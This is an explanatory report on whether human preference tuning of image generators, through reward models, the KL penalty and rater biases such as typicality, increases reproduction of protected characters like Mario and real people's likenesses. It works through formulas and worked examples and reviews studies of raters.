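# Whether human preference tuning rewards the reproduction of protected characters and real people's likenesses

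## How preference tuning works and what the question asks

Preference tuning further trains a generator, such as a text-to-image or video model, to produce outputs that people judge to be better. Developers first train the generator on captioned pictures from the web. They then collect judgments of its outputs from raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, and adjust it toward those the raters chose.

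Image generators learn to draw popular characters such as Nintendo's Mario, and the faces of famous people, from web images that show them repeatedly. If raters like an image better because they recognize who is in it, tuning on their choices could lead a generator to draw Mario for a user who asked only for "a video game plumber". Mario is a protected character, meaning a fictional character covered by copyright, trademark or both. A real person's likeness (a recognizable face, body or voice) can also be protected, chiefly by the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity. No known study has traced one generator from raters' preferences to unlawful output, so the evidence is piecemeal.

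### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related to them. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, describe diffusion as a forward process and a reverse process. The forward process adds random noise to a training image in many small steps until only noise remains. For the reverse process, a neural network receives a noisy image and estimates the noise in it, and training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that was added. After training, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image appears.

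Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. A text encoder, itself a network, converts the prompt into numbers that steer every denoising step. Classifier-free guidance adds further control by blending the prediction made with the prompt and the one made without it. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) explains that a stronger setting makes the image match the text more closely but reduces variety. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, which *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes as the other dominant formulation alongside diffusion. Flow matching joins image and noise by a straight line, and the network learns the direction of travel along it.

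The two hardly differ for this report's purposes. With both, one prompt can produce many images, depending on the random noise at the start. "A video game plumber" might produce Mario from one starting point and an anonymous man with a wrench from another. Preference tuning changes how often each appears.

Stable Diffusion can draw Mario because it was trained on LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images from the open web, and learned to associate names with the faces and costumes that repeatedly appear beside them. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how much repetition this takes. For hundreds of celebrities, politicians and art styles, they counted the training images that showed the subject (only about 60% of those whose captions mentioned it did), generated 1,000 new images of each, and measured the resemblance. Recognizable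 imitation began at roughly 200 to 600 training images. Because training a new model for every count would cost too much, they compared different people and styles, which assumes that nothing else affects both frequency and resemblance. They did not test fictional characters, but Mario presumably appears often enough to exceed a similar threshold easily.

### From a rater's choice to a tuned generator

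*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preference data through a web app in which a user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The paper's experiments used 583,747 such judgments from 4,375 users. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) instead hired labelers to rank images, considering both visual appeal and fit with the prompt.

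The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each image a number r, its reward for that prompt, and ties the chance of winning to the gap between two such numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When two images have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring image to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A reward model is a network that learns to output r for images it has never seen. Training makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the whole dataset. PickScore, the reward model trained on the Pick-a-Pic data, matched users' choices 70.5% of the time on a measure that gives half credit in some cases involving ties. Human annotators guessing the same choices scored 68.0%.

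A vote of this kind records which image won but not why. If Mario beats the anonymous plumber, the rater may have enjoyed recognizing him, or the Mario image may have been sharper or a better match for the words "video game". The reward model receives the same signal in each case.

The generator then has to earn reward without drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

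average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the generator as it was before preference tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities over images have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The product of the two is the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution:

p_tuned(x) = p_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

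Here x is an image, p_ref(x) and p_tuned(x) are its probabilities before and after tuning, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model draws Mario in 20% of its images for "a video game plumber", and the reward model scores every Mario half a point above every anonymous plumber. The ideal tuned model then draws Mario 40% of the time if β is 0.5, and 97% of the time if β is 0.1. If Mario and the anonymous plumbers score the same, the rate stays at 20% whatever β is. Regardless of the scores, the ideal tuned model can't produce an image that the reference model could never produce.

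Real training only approximates that solution, and developers use several methods. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces batches of images, and training shifts it toward those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected images relative to the reference model. Reward-gradient tuning, such as the DRaFT method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), traces the score back through the denoising steps to find which change in the weights would raise it. Fine-tuning on top-rated images is ordinary training on images rated above a threshold. Best-of-N selection leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of N generated images.

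These methods have moved from research into major models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) notes that Stable Diffusion 3 was tuned with DPO, and *Lens* (2026) describes a broader shift from plain fine-tuning toward preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice in detail. Several of the researchers work at Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by blind user votes. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million of those votes, covering images from more than 100 generators, and used it to tune two strong open models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. When they tuned FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, the reward kept climbing, but image quality soon leveled off and then fell. They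 therefore added automated checks that the image contained what the prompt requested and, for strict prompts, little else. The full method raised FLUX.2's leaderboard score by 69 points.

Ban and colleagues did not count characters or faces, but their filter for tuning prompts removed those that hinge on niche named entities and allowed widely recognizable ones, so prompts naming Mario could stay. They also observed that rewarding faithfulness to the prompt can push a generator to add objects that make the requested concepts easier to recognize. A red cap and a mustache would do that for "a video game plumber". If tuning rewards such additions, it could favor Mario even when raters have no special fondness for him.

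### Four links that can each fail

The suspicion that preference tuning rewards unlawful copying bundles four claims together:

1. **Raters favor recognizable subjects.** They prefer an output because it shows a known character or person, a hypothesized tendency called recognizability preference. It is narrower than typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer more typical or familiar outputs when quality is equal. The claim fails if Mario wins only when he is better drawn or fits the prompt better, or if raters mark him down as unoriginal.
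2. **Reward models learn this taste.** The claim fails if votes that turn on recognition are too few, or too inconsistent, to leave a trace in the scores.
3. **Tuning raises the rate of reproduction.** The claim fails if the KL penalty or a competing reward holds the generator back, or if the reference model already drew Mario every time.
4. **The resulting outputs are unlawful.** An image can show Mario beyond any doubt and still break no law, depending on the use and the jurisdiction.

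On the second link, reward models probably learn more than their makers intended. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and other scoring models with sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. For prompts about occupations, the scores correlated with women's share of each job's workforce. A model that favors the common depiction of a "nurse" might well favor the common depiction of a "video game plumber", although the audit tested only demographic traits, not characters.

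The third link depends on whether tuning can only make existing outputs more frequent or can also bring out new ones. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after reinforcement learning, using 32 images per prompt. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colors, one image from the tuned model was about as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the reference model. They call this sharpening. For spatial relations, the share of correct images rose from 16% to 94%, and the tuned model succeeded 93% of the time on the 31 prompts that the reference model had never satisfied in 32 attempts. They call this unlocking.

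Their reward came from an automatic object checker, not human raters, so extending the results to characters is inference. Sharpening would make Mario appear more often under prompts that already produce him occasionally. Unlocking would make him appear under prompts that never produced him before. But on Zhang and Liu's account, unlocking needs a weakness that many prompts share, and the link between one phrase and one character hardly qualifies, so sharpening seems more likely.

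The same experiments give reason to doubt that the KL penalty is a safeguard. The reference model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, and so did the model tuned with the penalty, while the model tuned without it drew the animal. A penalty that preserves this association would presumably also preserve one between "video game plumber" and Mario.

### Named and unnamed prompts

The meaning of a rise in reproduction after tuning depends on the prompt. In a named prompt, such as "Mario riding a bicycle", the user asks for the character by name. A rater who picks the more recognizable Mario is rewarding accuracy, and a generator that draws him more reliably after tuning has become better at following instructions. That may still create legal trouble, but it isn't evidence that raters prefer recognizability itself. In an unnamed prompt, such as "a video game plumber", the user only describes or suggests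 the subject. Mario isn't required, so a higher rate of Marios after tuning would need another explanation.

Preference datasets contain prompts that name people or characters. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT tidy up user-written prompts before their labelers saw the images. One of their examples originally mentioned the actor Robert Redford, the artist Greg Rutkowski and the Star Wars character Jacen Solo, but of those three names, the tidied version kept only Jacen Solo.

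Prompts that don't name a character can still produce it because captions tie the character to ordinary words as well as to its name. He, Huang and colleagues call this effect indirect anchoring in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024). They found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, and that the words most likely to trigger a character were generally those that appeared most often with its name in LAION captions. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and generative AI, reports that "well-known plumber" also produced Mario.

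The line between the two sorts of prompt is blurry. A long description of the cap, overalls and mustache identifies Mario almost as clearly as his name does. Even the short prompt may come from someone who wanted Mario. Kirstain and colleagues point out that their users judged images against their own idea, which the prompt might state incompletely. A fair test of whether raters prefer recognizable characters would therefore show them two images of plumbers, only one of them Mario, that are equal in quality and fit a prompt that doesn't name him equally well. To test the effect of tuning fairly, researchers would use the same set of unnamed prompts before and after tuning and compare how often the model produces Mario.

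### Near copies and redrawn characters

Such a count also needs a definition of reproduction. Memorization, a model's ability to reproduce what it learned in training, takes two forms. The first is a near copy of a single training item, such as a particular promotional picture of Mario with the same pose and background. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains mathematically how this can happen when a user enters the caption that accompanied the picture in training. Earlier research found that near copies are more likely for images that appear many times in the training set. The second form is a character or face learned from many items. For example, the generator can draw a recognizable Mario on a bicycle in watercolor even if no training image showed him that way. Verma and colleagues reserve "memorization" for near copies and call the second form "imitation".

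Researchers use different methods to detect near copies and redrawn characters. To find a near copy, they compare the output with individual training images, but a redrawn character may not closely match any of them. He and colleagues observe that characters appear in many poses, sizes and variations, which makes techniques designed for near-verbatim copies hard to apply. They instead used a vision-language model, GPT-4V, to judge whether a given character was present, and report that it was 82.5% accurate. For faces, Verma and colleagues used a face-recognition model.

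Preference tuning probably affects near copies of training images and redrawn characters and faces to different degrees. Raters seldom know which pictures a generator trained on, so they cannot reward an image for being a near copy, though they may reward it for being polished. They can, however, recognize Mario in any pose. If raters prefer subjects they recognize, the effect should appear mainly in redrawn characters and faces, and a search for near copies alone could miss it.

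## What theory predicts when raters prefer the familiar

The most developed theory of how a preference for the familiar affects a generative model comes from research on language models. After preference tuning, these models tend to give nearly the same answer whenever they receive the same prompt, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the raters, whereas most earlier explanations focused on the training method. They argue that if people favor typical text, even a perfect reward model and perfect training could narrow the output.

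Zhang and colleagues worked only with text, but their equations apply to any generator tuned with a KL penalty. Under them, typicality bias alone could make Mario appear more or less often for the prompt "a video game plumber", depending on how often the reference model already drew him.

### How a small bias sharpens the output

Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an output x into two parts:

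r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p_ref(x)

Here r_true(x) is how well the output does its job, p_ref(x) is its probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of typicality bias. The paper's formula also includes a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out. If α is positive and two outputs are equally good, the one that the reference model was more likely to produce gets the higher reward.

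The ideal tuned model multiplies p_ref(x) by e^(r(x)/β). With the new reward in place of r(x), the typicality part becomes e^((α/β) log p_ref(x)), which is the same as p_ref(x)^(α/β). Combining the two powers of p_ref(x) gives:

p_tuned(x) = p_ref(x)^γ × e^(r_true(x)/β) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/β

Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the formula is the standard one. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which amplifies the probability ratios between outputs. If one output was three times as likely as another of equal quality before tuning, it becomes nine times as likely when γ is 2 and 27 times when γ is 3. A stronger bias increases γ, and so does a weaker KL penalty.

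Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker, which matters most when many answers are equally good. Creative requests often have many equally good answers, as does "Name a US state". When they gave a tuned model that request directly, it answered California about 95% of the time, although a large sample of pretraining text contained a much broader mix of states.

### Mario at 30% and at 10%

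Suppose the reference model answers "a video game plumber" with Mario 30% of the time and with each of seven generic designs 10% of the time, and all eight are equally good. When γ is 2, each probability is squared, so Mario gets 0.09 and each generic design gets 0.01. Mario's new share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 7 × 0.01), or 56%. When γ is 3, it is 79%.

Suppose Mario and one of the generic designs trade places, so that a man in gray coveralls has the 30% and Mario is one of the seven at 10%. When γ is 2, the man in coveralls climbs to 56% and Mario falls to about 6%. When γ is 3, they reach 79% and 3%. Typicality bias makes a character more likely only where it is already the most likely output or close to it, and less likely elsewhere.

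When a prompt names Mario, close to 100% of outputs may already show him. Sharpening could still favor his standard costume and pose over unusual versions.

### A separate liking for known characters

Suppose instead that raters prefer recognizable characters and give every image of a known character a bonus b, however common or rare such images are. The ideal tuned model then multiplies the odds of drawing that character by e^(b/β). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same rule for language models whose outputs are grouped by problem-solving strategy. Each strategy's share of the outputs grows with the exponential of its reward divided by β.

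If b/β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. A 30% chance of drawing Mario becomes 54%, and a 10% chance becomes 23%. Unlike typicality bias, this preference raises his chances wherever the reference model can draw him at all. The half-point lead that took him from 20% to 40% in the previous section was a bonus of this kind.

The table combines the two effects for the same eight designs.

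| Raters' taste | Mario starts at 30%, as the likeliest design | Mario starts at 10%, behind a generic design at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 30% | 10% |
| Typicality bias, γ = 2 | 56% | 6% |
| Typicality bias, γ = 3 | 79% | 3% |
| Recognizability preference, b/β = 1 | 54% | 23% |
| Both, γ = 2 and b/β = 1 | 78% | 15% |
| Typicality bias with a dislike of known characters, γ = 2 and b/β = −1 | 32% | 2% |

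When Mario appears in 30% of outputs before tuning, either taste can produce roughly the same increase, so the increase alone isn't enough to tell which one the raters had. Prompts that only occasionally produce a character are more informative. If tuning makes Mario more common on those prompts and quality is equal, typicality bias is an unlikely cause.

Small preferences can have large effects if the KL penalty is weak. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate that when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two outputs that were equally likely before tuning 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. This describes the ideal solution, which real training may never reach. In principle, though, a preference for recognizable outputs could dominate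 what the model produces even if it is too slight to notice in any single vote.

### The evidence from text

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, which are language models before any tuning. They then used a Bradley–Terry regression to test whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

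Raters tended to prefer answers with higher log-probability. The estimate of α, the weight on log-probability, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log-probability to one above was associated with a 17 to 19 percentage point increase in an answer's chance of winning. On all 28,283 pairs, with a control for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

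They also checked four other preference datasets against five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Those results are weaker evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one dataset and another mixed human and automated judgments.

The regression shows that raters preferred more probable answers, but not that typicality was the reason. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization, and a strong language model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Length could also contribute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to choose longer answers, and *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability rises with length, at least in long reasoning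 answers. Zhang and colleagues' main regression did not control for length, so these two tendencies together could produce a positive α even if raters were indifferent to typicality.

The size of α is also hard to interpret because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, γ would then be about 1.03, not 6.7. The evidence therefore supports a positive α better than it supports any particular amount of sharpening.

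### What psychology adds

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis partly on two ideas from psychology. The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. Processing fluency is how easily people take something in, and they can mistake that ease for quality or truth. Either could make a rater prefer Mario to an unfamiliar character in overalls.

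Experiments with pictures of faces have produced mixed results. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, people found faces more pleasant the more often they had consciously seen them, but seeing faces without awareness had no effect. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues that found no preference for faces seen more often. In each experiment, 50 younger and 50 older adults saw 24 faces a varying number of times, then rated those faces and 24 new ones. The participants did rate younger faces higher than older ones, so the ratings could detect a preference.

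People can also tire of the familiar. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* reviews research in which overexposure led to boredom, and a meta-analysis that found a somewhat weaker mere-exposure effect for paintings and line drawings than for other stimuli. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* adds that fluency does not explain why people are sometimes drawn to novelty. A rater who has seen hundreds of generated Marios might well prefer an unfamiliar character.

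*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* also cites a study of Van Gogh paintings in which greater familiarity correlated with higher preference ratings. But a painting may be well known because people find it appealing, so the correlation doesn't show that familiarity caused the liking. Likewise, Mario may be famous partly because his design is appealing.

Even where familiarity does increase liking, typicality may not be the right name for the effect. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a theory by Brielmann and Dayan that resembles Zhang and colleagues' formula. In the theory, an object's aesthetic value is proportional to its likelihood under the viewer's internal model of the world, which experience keeps updating. But Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the generator's probabilities instead of the viewer's. A rater may have seen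 Mario thousands of times while the reference model draws him for only 10% of plumber prompts. Mario would then be the most familiar design to the rater but less typical, under the formula, than the man in coveralls.

Mere exposure therefore supports a preference for the recognizable at least as well as it supports typicality bias. These preferences can conflict. PsyPost's *a recognizable face can destroy the beauty in averageness effect* describes a face-rating study by Halberstadt and colleagues, in which blending celebrities' faces made them more attractive to students from another country but less attractive to students from the celebrities' own country.

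### Why images are harder

The value of α from HelpSteer doesn't carry over to images because the fit used probabilities of text tokens. A new fit would need a measure of how typical an image is, and the obvious candidate, its probability under the generator, works badly.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. They found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of face photographs, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. Plainer pictures scored higher, and blurring a picture raised its score. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 12,000 generated images. Those with the highest likelihood showed simple subjects on clean backgrounds,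 whether or not they were well drawn.

The most probable output can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. Typical sequences have about 60 heads. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to explain why models can assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than ordinary ones. Applied literally, the term α log p_ref(x) would reward blank backgrounds and blur. It might even favor a flat, simply colored Mario over a detailed photograph of a plumber, but only because the picture is simple.

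Variety within each design causes another problem. The worked example treated Mario as a single output, but a generator can draw him in many poses. Suppose his 30% is split equally among three poses, and each of the seven generic designs still has 10%. All ten outputs are then equally likely, so typicality bias leaves Mario at 30% whatever γ is. A near copy of one training picture concentrates its probability in almost identical images, so the formula, taken literally, would strongly favor it, even though raters would seldom recognize it as a copy.

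It is more plausible that raters respond to the subject as a whole. p_ref would then be the share of the reference model's images that show Mario in any pose, as in the worked example. Researchers could estimate this share by generating many images and counting those that show Mario, then test whether raters prefer more common subjects when quality and fit with the prompt are equal. Until someone measures α that way, the theory can predict the direction of the effect for a given prompt but not its size.

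Raters might also penalize copying. Someone who asks for an original mascot and gets Mario has reason to rate the image lower, and so does a paid rater told to reward originality. In the model, this penalty makes b negative. If γ is 2 and b/β is −1, Mario's share goes from 30% to 32%, because the dislike nearly cancels the sharpening. A character's share could therefore stay the same after tuning even if raters have two strong tastes that offset each other.

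### Other causes of lost variety

Later work gives several causes of mode collapse besides typicality bias, so a loss of variety after tuning is not enough to establish that bias. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the usual training objective can concentrate the output even without typicality bias, because a weak KL penalty turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Neither result contradicts Zhang and colleagues, because a typicality bias would be one more source of the reward differences that such training amplifies.

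The timing of the loss fits their account less well. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and only another 4% during DPO. A version trained on broader data lost 38% and then 23% in the same two stages. In both versions, most of the loss came before the model saw any preference pairs. The 23% loss still leaves a substantial role for preference tuning, although some of the pairs in that version reflected GPT's judgments rather than people's.

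Some of the loss was also desirable. On a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the narrowing to less variety among correct answers and the rest to the disappearance of wrong ones. Something similar could happen with images. If the reference model draws Mario well because he appeared so often in its training data, but often draws anonymous plumbers badly, then rewarding good drawing would make Mario more common even if raters don't care who he is. In the formula, that effect is part of r_true.

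Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of language models through training to test whether they come to prefer predictable writing as their own writing becomes more predictable. As measured by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other, almost entirely because of supervised fine-tuning. But when the same models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one barely changed. The data rule out an increase of more than about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most. This weakens the idea that preference training generally makes models prefer typical writing, but the experiment tested language models as judges, not reward models trained on human votes or the human raters themselves.

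Mode collapse is not inevitable either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that some models start with too much variety and others with too little, and that fine-tuning on enough human answers moves both toward the human level. But they note that more data would not remove a bias in the preferences themselves. If raters favor known characters, collecting more of their votes would only teach a reward model that preference more accurately.

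In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety in tuned image generators to the reward model rather than the raters. They observe that HPS-v2.1, a common reward model, scores smooth, glossy images higher than people would, and that generators tuned on it drift toward a uniform look, including similar faces. Such a generator could keep drawing the same unknown face without drawing any famous person more often. Loss of variety is therefore weak evidence about protected characters or real people's likenesses unless someone also checks who appears in the images.

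## Whether raters and reward models favor familiar subjects

PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward were trained on about 1.5 million human choices between images. Some of the prompts name fictional characters and actors, so the choices might show whether raters favor subjects they recognize. The choices are hard to interpret, though, because a recognizable Mario also matches a prompt that names him. Better-controlled experiments on faces, occupations and animals suggest that reward models favor attractive and typical subjects, but these experiments did not include characters.

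### What raters had to judge

Raters did a different task for each dataset. For Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's data, Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The app simply told them to click the image they personally preferred, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

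For HPD v2, the dataset behind HPS v2, Wu and colleagues hired 50 labelers with no special training in art. They instructed the labelers to prefer an attractive image to a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one fit the prompt better, and to choose by fit to the prompt when two images were about equally appealing.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used workers from an annotation company, who scored each image from 1 to 7 for fit with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and then ranked the whole set. Fidelity meant that things had their proper shape and features, and the guidelines' first example was that Spider-Man should have only two legs. Both groups of paid raters worked mainly or entirely with prompts from *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion.

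| | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | ImageRewardDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Users of a web app | 50 hired labelers | Workers from an annotation company |
| Prompts | Written by the users themselves | User prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, plus photo captions | User prompts |
| What counts most | Personal preference | Aesthetic appeal | Fidelity and harmlessness |
| Role of the prompt | Up to the user | Decides close cases | Usually ranks below fidelity |
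| Unfamiliar names | Rarely an issue, since users chose the words | Search for sample images online | Search for reference images online |

None of these instructions told raters to mark an image down for showing a protected character or a real person. Xu and colleagues' guidelines define harm mainly as pornographic, violent, prejudiced or disturbing images. Raters could flag prompts that contained personal information, but the guidelines mention neither copyright nor likeness. Xu and colleagues suggest that human feedback could make researchers less reliant on training data with copyright problems. It may reduce that reliance, but a rater who checks a generated Spider-Man against reference pictures still rewards the output that looks most like him.

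The advice to search online also affects what the votes can mean. Both paid groups worked with machine translations of English prompts, and Xu and colleagues anticipated in their guidelines that many references to Western culture would be unfamiliar. Some raters may therefore have first seen a character when they looked it up to vote. Their votes could reward accuracy but could hardly reflect years of fondness for the character. Pick-a-Pic users presumably knew the characters they asked for, so their votes should show a stronger preference for recognizable characters than votes in the other two datasets. Nobody appears to have made that comparison.

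### Names in the prompts

Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite prompts to remove whatever had nothing to do with an image's main content, such as authors and online platforms. This explains why ChatGPT removed the artist Greg Rutkowski from a prompt about the Star Wars character Jacen Solo but kept the character. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT also removed Robert Redford, since the user had apparently wanted the character to have his face. One example isn't enough to tell whether the rewriting removed actors more often than characters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that public figures may remain in the prompts.

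It is unclear how many prompts name a character or celebrity. *DiffusionDB* used language software to extract named entities from 1.8 million distinct prompts and charted the most common phrases. *Civiverse* (2024) used the same software on about 6 million prompts and ranked the most popular personal names, mainly to measure how often people imitate artists. But the software labels both Rutkowski and Redford as "person", and may do the same for Jacen Solo. Artists could easily make up most of the total, since Wu and colleagues found Rutkowski's name alone in about 15% of DiffusionDB prompts. A useful count would have to separate artists, actors and characters.

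Xu and colleagues provide slightly more relevant data, because their raters assigned each prompt a main subject. People were the largest category, with 3,360 of 8,878 prompts (38%). But that category combines famous and anonymous people, and there was no category for fictional characters.

The number of prompts would also be a poor guide to the number of votes. In Pick-a-Pic, Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times made up 4.7% of distinct prompts but 34.9% of the comparisons. A few enthusiasts who kept asking for the same character could have cast many of the votes on it. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they reduced this problem by giving less weight to comparisons whose prompts appeared more often.

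Some prompts suggest a character without naming one. Xu and colleagues mention "an anthropomorphic duck in a blue shirt in the style of zootopia" as an example of an unreal subject that generators may draw badly. The prompt names a Disney film, but its description also fits Donald Duck, who isn't in that film. Asking raters to choose between Donald and a newly invented duck would reveal more about whether they prefer recognizable characters than asking them to judge many images of a named character such as Jacen Solo.

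### Why votes on named prompts are ambiguous

For the prompt about Jacen Solo, a rater should prefer an image that resembles him to one of an anonymous man in similar armor under all three sets of instructions, even if the rater has no general preference for recognizable characters.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the recognizable image's lead has two parts:

r(recognizable) − r(anonymous) = a + b

Here *a* is the credit for matching the prompt, and *b* is the bonus for showing someone the rater knows. If the recognizable image wins 73% of the time, its total lead, *a* + *b*, is one point. That point could come entirely from *a*, or half of it could come from *b*. More votes on prompts that name the subject would measure the sum more precisely, but they would not separate *a* from *b*. If a prompt doesn't name the subject and both images fit it equally well, *a* is zero and the lead equals *b*.

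A reward model trained on prompts that name a character might still reward images of that character when the prompt doesn't name it. PickScore converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and scores how closely they match. If "video game plumber" produces numbers close to those for "Mario", a picture of Mario could score well under either prompt. The model would then behave as if raters preferred recognizable subjects, even if they had only rewarded accuracy.

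The same ambiguity affects other results from these datasets. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images made with strong classifier-free guidance (a scale of 9) to those made with weaker guidance (a scale of 3). Stronger guidance reduces variety and improves fit with the prompt, so users may have preferred these images because they were more typical or because they matched the prompt better.

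### A test with celebrity photographs

Mannering and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to rank faces without a prompt. They recruited 51 participants online and excluded four who withdrew consent or did not finish, leaving 47. They told participants that every face was AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other half came from a generator trained on that collection. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference, and rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

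The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated faces could not explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they ranked by quality (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if attractiveness made no difference. The effect was larger when they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Faces that seemed more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, but the evidence for this was weaker.

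Faces that seemed more familiar did not rank significantly higher. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether people prefer recognizable subjects in the setting where preference data comes from. It is evidence against a strong preference, at least for faces, but weaker evidence against a slight one. Mannering and colleagues give no p-value or effect size for familiarity. If participants were split evenly between the two instructions, each group had about 23 people, enough to reliably detect only average effects of about half a standard deviation or more. A smaller effect could still matter, because slight differences in reward can lead to large changes in output when the KL penalty is weak.

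A familiarity rating is also ambiguous. A participant may find a face familiar because they recognize the actor or because its features are ordinary. Participants who believed that all the faces were generated may have dismissed a resemblance to an actor as a coincidence. Participants may also not have known many of the celebrities. The lack of an effect for faces can't be extended to a fictional character like Mario, because people can recognize him from his cap and overalls alone and may have played his games since childhood.

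The attractiveness result also has weaknesses. Participants rated the faces after ranking them, so they may have called a face attractive partly because they had just ranked it highly. Attractive photographs could also have had better lighting or sharper focus, although none of the real ones was labeled blurry in the dataset.

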